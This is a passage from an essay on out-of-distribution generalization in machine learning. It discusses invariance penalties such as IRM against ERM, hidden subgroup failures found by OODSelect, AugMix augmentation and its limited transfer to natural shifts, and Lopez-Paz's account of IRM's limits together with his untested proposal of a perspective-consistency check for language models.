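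But a benchmark that can't reveal a benefit from the penalties doesn't support them either. Support would have to come from natural shifts with harmful cues, and there is little evidence that the penalties outperform ERM on those. The tissue slides in WILDS contain such a cue, since Gao and colleagues improved results on them by randomising stain colours, yet IRM had no consistent advantage across the WILDS datasets. IRM did much better than ERM on biographies where gender was the cue, but the experimenters had set the cue's strength and reversed it completely, so the shift wasn't natural.

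A strong positive correlation suggests that exploiting more cues did no harm overall, but the absence of a correlation does not prove that a cue is to blame. The correlation would also vanish if the test were so hard that every model was close to guessing.

Harmful shifts may be more common than results on whole test sets suggest. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called OODSelect to search for groups of test examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. The paper reports such groups in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test set. This challenges the argument that if most real test sets show accuracy on the line, harmful shifts are rare and ERM is the right default.

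A search like this can turn up groups that look bad by chance, or collect examples that are just hard. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that the researchers separated out the most misclassified examples to avoid confusing difficulty with spurious cues. It also describes the groups as semantically coherent, which chance alone would not produce. This is good evidence that an overall score can hide harm to part of the test set. It doesn't show whether an invariance penalty would repair that harm, and a user would still have to weigh any improvement against losses on the remaining examples.

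The most useful next step would be to run the penalties on natural datasets that pass the test. The later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* says that only a few existing datasets pass it, and suggests building more such datasets around events that change how data arise, such as a pandemic.

### From artificial perturbations to natural shifts

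If natural environments rarely expose the right cue, researchers can try to create the variation themselves. AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a well-known attempt. It makes two altered copies of each training image by blending several chains of simple edits, such as rotation and changes of contrast. It then penalises disagreement between the predictions p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the original and the two copies:

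λ · ⅓ [ KL(p₁ ‖ m) + KL(p₂ ‖ m) + KL(p₃ ‖ m) ], where m is the average of the three predictions.

A paired penalty on outputs made image classifiers considerably more accurate on pictures with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, including kinds absent from training.

Taori and colleagues tested in 2020 whether robustness to artificial image damage carries over to natural changes, such as newly collected photographs. They compared about 200 models trained to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Because a better model usually scores higher on every test set, they measured how far each model's OOD accuracy exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict. By that measure, they found little or no transfer from artificial damage to natural shifts. The main exception to the generally poor results was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in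 several cases but left much of the gap between ordinary and OOD accuracy.

Hendrycks and colleagues later found that artificial alterations did improve accuracy on some natural shifts, particularly changes in texture and fine image detail, such as paintings of familiar objects. The same methods did not help with others, such as photographs from different countries.

These findings are compatible if augmentation helps when the edits vary what will change in the new distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features, which helps if the user happens to pick edits that cancel the harmful cues. Gao and colleagues could choose such edits deliberately because they knew that hospitals stain slides differently. Edits unrelated to the new conditions can do harm. Moayeri and colleagues found, for example, that adversarially trained models relied more on backgrounds.

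Transfer in the other direction is poor too. Dong and colleagues added corruptions such as wind noise and blurred video to their test environments, and all the methods they tested lost a lot of accuracy, including those that had beaten ERM on clean data from new environments.

For CmIR, this means that its good scores with unfamiliar kinds of noise say little about how it would handle unfamiliar speakers.

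### Lopez-Paz's explanation

In December 2026, Lopez-Paz, who helped create both IRM and DomainBed, gave two reasons for IRM's limited success. First, each label supplies only a few bits of information, which is very little for working out which mechanism a model should learn. Second, the original two-level problem is so hard to solve that researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1.

Both are real difficulties, but they also apply to Coloured MNIST, so they can't fully explain why IRM has no lead on natural images. Coloured MNIST labels carry one bit each, and IRMv1 still reached 70.2%, against a ceiling of 75%, when its settings were chosen using test data. The choice of environments, which Lopez-Paz also calls a central obstacle, seems at least as important.

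He now has more hope for language models, whose long answers reveal more about how they reached a conclusion. He proposes asking a model which perspectives might change the answer to a question, having it answer from each, and then asking it what the answers have in common. For a patient's symptoms, these might be the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have no common core, the model should decline to answer.

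This procedure replaces the training penalty with a check when the model is used, so there is no λ to choose. It still needs suitable environments, because it can only test the variations the model generates. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the perspectives all come from one model and may share errors from its training data, and he suggests using other models, retrieved documents or experiments to catch these. He presents the procedure as a sketch and reports no test of it.

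Lopez-Paz also considers the objection that scale will make invariance methods unnecessary, because a model trained on enough data would see every cue under every condition. Taori and colleagues' results give this some support, since varied data helped where most specialised methods did not. Lopez-Paz replies that new environments keep appearing, so a model will always be used in some situations that its training data doesn't cover. That is surely right, but it doesn't show that an explicit invariance method would handle the new cases any better than more data would.
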